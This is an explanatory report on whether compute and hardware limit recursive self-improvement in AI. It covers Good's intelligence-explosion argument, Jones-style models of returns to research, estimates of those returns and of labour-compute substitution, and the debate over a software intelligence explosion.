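# Whether compute and hardware limit recursive self-improvement in AI, and how to measure the automation of AI research

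## What is recursive self-improvement, and where does computing power enter?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research yields better AI, each advance could speed up the next. The idea dates from the 1960s and was a thought experiment for decades, but it has since become a practical matter. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

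AI progress depends on data and computing power, or "compute", as well as research work. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. A company can put a new AI system to work as a researcher almost at once, but it cannot increase its supply of chips nearly as fast. How far the loop can run therefore depends on how heavily the research relies on compute.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

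The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

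These premises imply a better designer but not an explosion, because they leave open how large each improvement is and how long it takes to find. If the easy improvements go first, the first machine might design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor might manage a gain of 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Each machine would be a better designer than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

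In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. Chan and colleagues point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Good could still be right, because the gains get larger if ability grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Logic alone cannot settle which grows faster.

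The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it in works of 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that works on its own mind. In a 2008 line that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he described the task as "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". In today's rather different loop, a company's existing models write code and run experiments for a new model.

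In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated Good's problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the reaction had not depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy, but the speed of any feedback loop depends on both the gain per round and how long each round takes.

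### Four things that share a name

The term now has quite different meanings. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses it more narrowly to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company expects the present trend to reach that point only "given enough compute". The broad sense suits a question about limits better because it does not assume success, but it covers four situations that need to be distinguished.

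AI help with research is the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, and it already exists. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automation. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of such help.

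Full automation means that AI systems can do all of the research without people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that can be automated from research that has been. They define research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

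Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. If AI help doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays at its new level, that is a one-off speed-up and does not qualify. A pace that keeps rising because of more chips does not qualify either. Full automation of AI research could arrive without self-sustaining acceleration if each improvement is hard enough to find, and some acceleration could in principle begin while people still do part of the work.

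An intelligence explosion is a very rapid, accelerating rise in AI capabilities driven by recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe it as years of advances within months or less. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a mathematical definition, under which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. These definitions are not equivalent, since Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become literally infinite. The claim is that such a curve might fit for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capabilities, before some limit slows the growth. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms and data alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

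### Where a new model uses compute

A new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the design of the network or a different mix of training data. Coming up with these ideas uses no compute when a person does it, and a little when an AI system does, because the system has to run.

Testing the idea takes more computation. Researchers train one small model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. A gain in a small model can vanish in a large one, so they repeat the comparison with larger models and try to extrapolate to the size they want. Experimental compute is the computation used for all these runs, including the many that yield nothing useful.

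The company then carries out the final training of the model it intends to use. In the first and longest part, the model learns to predict text, in a run that can take three months or more. Developers next shape the model's behaviour and skills in post-training. In one common method, which Salvaggio describes, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces the patterns behind successful attempts. Training compute is the computation used in this final training, including post-training.

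Once a model is trained, every answer it gives requires inference compute, the computation needed to run it. The use that matters most for recursive self-improvement is inside the company that developed the model, where copies of it help build the next model by writing code, proposing ideas and launching experiments.

Final training runs are the best-known use of research compute, but they account for a small share of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent into experiments. Training models, doing experiments and running AI researchers all require the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips has less compute left for their experiments.

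### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, a developer could match its skill at predicting text with 1/700 of the compute. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

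Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In 2026, a developer using ten times as much physical compute as GPT-2 required would have 7,000 times its effective compute, with a factor of 10 from hardware and a factor of 700 from software. Combining the two in one measure is convenient but can be a little misleading, because a saving at GPT-2's size may not carry over to far larger models. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would have to allow for scale and for skills other than predicting text.

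Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, which matters just as much for the self-improvement loop. In the mathematical models Ord examines, the amount of AI research labour equals the compute devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so doubling the efficiency doubles the labour the same chips can do.

Economists describe the strength of such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more research labour brings 0.4 per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities around the loop, from algorithms to capabilities and from capabilities back to new algorithms, to find out how strongly an improvement today contributes to later ones. A shortage of chips can lower these elasticities.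 Suppose AI researchers produce ten times as many ideas, but the company only has enough chips to test as many as before. Most of the extra ideas then go untested, and the elasticity from capabilities to new algorithms falls towards zero.

### Software alone, or the pace of hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the view that software progress could accelerate itself on existing chips, and Chan and colleagues give a recent version of it. On this view, once AI systems do research as well as experts, a single company's chips could run a workforce far larger than its human staff. Each software advance then makes that workforce larger, faster or more able without new chips, and the company can put the improved systems to work almost immediately. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at the present pace of efficiency gains,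 the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Proponents accept that experiments need chips, but they expect able researchers to get more out of each experiment and to learn from small models much of what now takes large ones.

The opposing view is that chips, experiments or electricity would hold progress to roughly the pace at which hardware grows. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) explains that AI assistance speeds up only the research work. It adds no chips by itself, and every new experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Linch, who regards the acceleration as real and dangerous, draws a comparison with the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time by thinking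 twice as fast. History lends the view some support, because algorithms have improved while compute was also growing quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the improvement depended on that growth. If hardware sets the pace, AI systems doing research could still bring a large speed-up, but it would level off once they had used the available chips as well as they could.

Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends partly on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues accept that if they must, the limited data suggest such an explosion is not possible. They do not know whether experiments must grow this way, and they call the evidence on compute mixed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI researchers as divided over whether such an explosion can happen at all.

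### How much warning there would be

If hardware sets the pace, outsiders can see much of what is coming, because chip factories take years to build and new power stations and data centres are hard to hide. A software explosion would offer few such signs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model, and that post-training takes much less. Forethought therefore expects an explosion from software alone to be the most sudden kind, and one that also needs better chips or more factories to be more gradual. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so the latest public model could be one or more rounds behind the latest internal one.

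Governments and developers need time to measure AI capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Faster progress could outpace this work, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The two camps disagree about whether the acceleration can compound on the available chips.

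A few companies hold most of the data that could settle the dispute. Chan and colleagues want to know how these companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators it must report. The figures that companies do publish can be hard to interpret. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were writing more than 80 per cent of its approved code, but that figure fits either view, since engineers who no longer type their own code may wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

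## Would fully automated research speed up or fade on fixed hardware?

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and their developer gets no more chips. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Economists had already developed a model of this contest for human research. Its simplest version ignores any shortage of compute for experiments, so it gives a rather favourable picture of what AI researchers could do on fixed hardware.

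### Research with diminishing returns

The economist Charles Jones (1995) wanted to explain why growth in rich countries had stayed roughly steady although the number of researchers had risen many times over. Applied to AI, his equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed in percentage terms:

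growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

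A team of constant size therefore progresses more and more slowly. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes a year, the third takes two years and the tenth takes 256 years. To keep the pace steady, research effort has to grow fast enough that R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, a developer needs four times the effort to double efficiency.

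### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

In 2017 Jones wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Cunningham and colleagues credit the three with deriving the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. They also describe Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" framework as an early formal model of how AI progress might take off. Several later models apply Jones's equation to AI systems that improve their own algorithms.

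In these models, research effort (R) on fixed chips rises in proportion to the AI's efficiency (A). Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If r is 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

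Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Infinitely many such doublings would take about 46 months in total, so efficiency in the model reaches infinity by then. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last, so the second takes 7.4 months and the third 9.1.

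| Gain in efficiency | Time at r = 0.7 | Time at r = 1 | Time at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 4.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| About 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 136 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |

The paths are fairly close together at first. A developer on the r = 1.2 path would reach a 32-fold gain only about seven months earlier than one on the r = 1 path, and measurements of AI progress are rough enough to hide much of that difference.

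No real research programme could follow the r = 1.2 path to its end. After five doublings, the next one would have to take three months, about as long as a training run for a leading model takes now. After 38 doublings, the next would have to take less than a day. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They also expect r to drop below 1 eventually, as algorithms approach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

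### Estimates of the return to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of some output by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For the US economy as a whole, r is far below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measured output by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. The ratio is about 0.27, and the paper's central estimate is about 0.32, with λ set to 1 and β at 3.1. If AI research were like research in the US economy as a whole, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last.

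Software seems to give better returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, a chess program updated frequently since 2013. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in compute, and measured research effort by the number of tests run each day. Their statistical model gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the annual growth in efficiency (55 per cent) by the annual growth in tests (23 per cent) would have given 2.4, but that method works only if both have grown steadily for long enough. The choice of method therefore determines whether the estimate falls below or above the threshold.

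For four more kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for the growth of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible values for r and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
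| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

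The highest of these numbers has a rather weak basis, because nobody directly measured the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, together with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and the third starts at 1.07. They think these figures make a software intelligence explosion hard to rule out, but they see large problems with the data.

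Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues, along with Eth and Davidson, for the finding that algorithmic progress would not accelerate without feedback from AI. This finding is compatible with Eth and Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion. With a fixed human team, progress fades whenever β is above zero, but a workforce that grows with each improvement could more than offset that slowdown.

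### Why the estimates are weak

The estimate of λ for AI looks suspiciously high. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, β is 1.01 and λ is 1.40. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones introduced λ to allow for duplicated work, which should make progress less than twice as fast. The data do not determine λ precisely, and Erdil and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 6 for computer vision. But we would also expect a high λ if the number of researchers stood in for something else that was growing at the same time, as computing power was.

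Chan and colleagues warn that the growth of compute probably biases r upwards. Suppose that efficiency doubles twice in a year while the number of researchers doubles once. If we count only researchers as research effort, r is 2. But suppose that half of research spending goes on chips for experiments, and that the number of these chips doubles three times that year. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average over its inputs, weighted by spending. By that measure, research effort has doubled twice, so r is only 1. The bias could be worse if some of the best algorithms only help in larger training runs.

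The choice of whom to count has a similar effect. For a chess program, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group usually grows faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in researchers means a lower r for the same gain in efficiency. If efficiency doubles every year, a narrow count that also doubles every year gives an r of 1, while a broad count that doubles every two years gives an r of 2. Progress may also cause some of the growth in researchers, since people tend to join a field when it looks promising.

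It is also unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much compute each one needs to work. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Ord observes that a model in which AI improves only by needing less compute to run describes an explosion of labour, and that we can learn little from it about intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also use the research to make its systems more capable.

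Chan and colleagues give further reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from better software around the model. One brilliant researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case better AI systems would add more to research than a head count implies.

The low estimate for the US economy, 0.32, is no more secure. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for telling λ apart from β. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out, at the usual significance level, that research effort as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect on productivity. The estimate therefore offers only limited support for pessimism about AI.

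The growth of compute is the most serious of these problems for the question of fixed hardware. All the AI estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so r could be somewhat above 1 in those data and still be below 1 on fixed chips.

### The strength of the whole loop

The condition that r must exceed 1 is based on the assumption that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and trace each step in the feedback loop.

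Efficiency accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in A increases dA/dt, the speed of improvement, by more than 1 per cent. Part of the effect is direct. In Jones's equation, a 1 per cent rise in A changes the speed by 1−β per cent with research effort held fixed. The rest of the effect goes round the loop. Say that 1 per cent more efficiency raises AI capability by c per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by e per cent. Since 1 per cent more effort raises the speed by λ per cent, the loop as a whole adds λ × e × c per cent. Acceleration therefore requires

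(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × e × c > β, and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × e × c > 1

For research to speed up, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research (r), the response of research effort to capability (e), and the response of capability to efficiency (c). If e and c are both 1, r must exceed 1. If e is 0.5 and c is still 1, r must exceed 2.

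On fixed hardware, e is probably below 1. In the example of a company that spends half its research budget on chips for experiments, better AI increases only the labour half of research effort. If e is 0.5 and c and r are both 1, the product is 0.5 and progress fades, although counting researchers alone would have given an r of 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat the ability to readily replace compute with research labour as a separate condition for an explosion. Tasks that only people can do would also lower e.

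All three factors can change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needs no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If code already runs a calculation at half a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could accelerate for a while as AI improves the parts it is good at, then slow down when the other parts account for most of the compute.

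A spurt might also be limited to certain skills. The loop depends only on the abilities that AI needs to find better algorithms, and researchers can often check this work quickly by running the code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for AI that keeps getting better at AI research without a similar acceleration in skills that are harder to check. Ord similarly argues that, even with unlimited effective compute, it is unclear whether current methods would produce systems that do well where there is no clean way to score an answer.

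### The time once round the loop

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with each discovery immediately making the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, often train that system, and then put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He argues that models that leave it out make growth to infinity look much easier than it is.

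Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and the gain per round is the square of its current level. If growth is continuous, efficiency becomes infinite within the time of a single round. If each gain arrives only at the end of a round, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but if every round takes the same time, efficiency stays finite because only a finite number of rounds can be completed by any date.

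For that to happen, the rounds would have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on add up to two years. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many of them would not fit into any finite time. Ord proves that the gains can even get smaller from round to round, provided that they add up without limit. The most important factor is how fast the rounds shorten.

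In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling took two years, speed would become infinite after four. Eth and Davidson consider a software version, in which AI systems make their own training faster and so shorten every later round. Neither they nor Ord think this could go on indefinitely.

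Ord accepts that some loops are already very short, since an AI system can rewrite the software around it within seconds. But he expects the gains from this to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same, and a better pre-training process takes months to produce results. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time of a complete loop anywhere near zero.

If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened each round. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, progress would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the systems approached some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. If that percentage kept rising, growth would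 stay faster than exponential until the systems neared the ceiling.

This makes an explosion difficult to recognise from data. A measure of AI ability might grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord shows that a steady rise of this kind does not lead to infinity, although many economic models would imply that it does. He regards an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability that nobody has reached. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

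### How fast and how far it could go

Growth can be alarming without approaching infinity. Ord notes that if AI sped up progress tenfold and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI research could be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, making a year's worth of progress at the current pace in about five weeks. They use the average values from Ho and Whitfill, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software alone is raising training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

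The suspicious value of λ affects the result less than it might seem to. If λ were 1 and β were low enough to keep r the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months. The result depends much more on the conditions Chan and colleagues attach to it, which are that r stays near 1.4 while efficiency rises roughly 500-fold, and that compute, data and training time do not slow progress.

A return to research below 1 would not rule out a large burst of progress either. Suppose that r is 0.7, β is 1 and efficiency has been doubling every six months, and that full automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The pace jumps fivefold, so the next doubling takes little more than a month. Progress then slows with each doubling, but takes about 21 months to return to its old pace. By then efficiency has risen more than 200-fold, which would have taken almost four years at the old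 pace.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) ran simulations over a range of assumptions about the initial speed-up from full automation, the return to research and the distance to the limits of better software. They think a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the gains from more compute. These odds are informed guesses, because the simulations rely on uncertain estimates of the return to research and even more uncertain estimates of the limits of software.

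## Can more research labour make up for too few experiments?

Full automation would give a developer far more researchers, but they would still have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he does not find it convincing in the end. The objection has three premises:

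1. AI research needs experimental compute as well as research labour.
2. Labour is a poor substitute for experimental compute.
3. A developer cannot get many more chips in the short run.

If all three are true, there is a limit to how much AI labour can speed up research, however plentiful that labour is. Sceptics add that the faster pace would not last, because later ideas take more experiments to find. The main disagreement is over how well labour can replace compute. Hardly anyone disputes that research needs experiments or that chips take time to obtain.

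### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists often describe substitution between two inputs with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) is the elasticity of the pace with respect to compute at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1−ρ). When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits the pace, and when σ is above 1, either input can stand in for the other.

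If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term is then left, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. For example, if K is fixed at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so no number of AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is today. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

The table gives the pace of progress relative to today when labour grows, compute stays fixed and α is 0.5.

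| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small differences in ρ change the results greatly at the right of the table but very little at the left. A company with ten times its present research labour would therefore struggle to tell from its own progress whether it faced a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

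Davidson considers α less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but raising it to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8. A higher α may well be more realistic. Ho and Whitfill guess that leading AI companies spend 59 to 75 per cent of their research money on compute, and in a standard economic model α equals that share if companies spend efficiently. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also found that research on two computer vision tasks was notably more capital-intensive than traditional research.

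A ceiling on the pace of research still allows a large burst of progress. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, λ and β are both 1, and unlimited AI labour immediately raises the pace of research to a ceiling of 32 times its old pace. Efficiency growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, returning to its old rate once efficiency has risen 32-fold. That rise takes about eight months, compared with two and a half years at the old rate. With a ceiling of 4, the burst raises efficiency only fourfold, in six and a half months instead of a year. If β is 0.5 and the ceiling is 32, efficiency rises about 1,000-fold in 17 months.

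Growth after the burst depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when growth on fixed chips would be explosive. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive under the familiar condition that the return to research, r, exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−α) must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

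Researchers disagree even about the middle case, in which σ for labour and compute is about 1. According to METR (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes a value close to this. Davidson thinks the returns to software research would then be comfortably high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill conclude the opposite, because with α at two-thirds they have to divide their central estimates of r by three, which lowers them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

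### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will use a lot more compute per worker, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

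ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per worker when wages double relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and there would be no ceiling.

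They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. To count experiments near the size of the largest training runs, they divided research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

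The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as expected if they were replacing labour with a cheaper input. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of one large experiment rose faster than wages. If research depends on large experiments, companies were spending a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour.

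The data cannot show which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Josh You estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over time could bias both estimates.

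Other data were rough too. The headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff, and many wages came from job postings and salary websites. The method also treats all workers as equally good and assumes companies can buy the mix of inputs they want at market prices, which is a strong assumption for scarce chips and star researchers.

Whitfill and Wu say their results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried. With DeepMind alone, for which they had the best wage data, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. With α at 0.5, that implies a ceiling of more than 300.

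The baseline version uses somewhat better data. However, adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference if the baseline were correct, and it reversed the result. The second version is also hard to take literally. Linch cites METR's finding that AI help has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which could not happen if σ were exactly zero and experiments were the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

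### Lessons from ordinary industries

There is no good estimate of σ for AI, so sceptics have looked at other parts of the economy. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses as its main example a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ between labour and capital is 0.7 in American manufacturing. Epoch AI considers this low enough for a software explosion to end before efficiency has risen tenfold. The arithmetic above gives a similar answer. With α at 0.5, the ceiling is about 5, and if λ and β are 1, the burst ends after roughly a fivefold gain.

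Epoch AI also points out that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress of the kinds of software it has studied, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, although Epoch AI accepts that it does not show how far labour could replace them. Epoch AI also argues that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries and more recently with AI, and that the benefits have been marginal. This is weaker evidence about compute, because the tasks left to people could also have held research back. METR's finding at Anthropic also suggests that the benefits are no longer marginal, though a doubling is still far from an explosion.

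Epoch AI does not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research, but it considers a software explosion unlikely by default. It gives the same reason in an essay on why advanced AI may take decades, and adds that real-world data could also be scarce.

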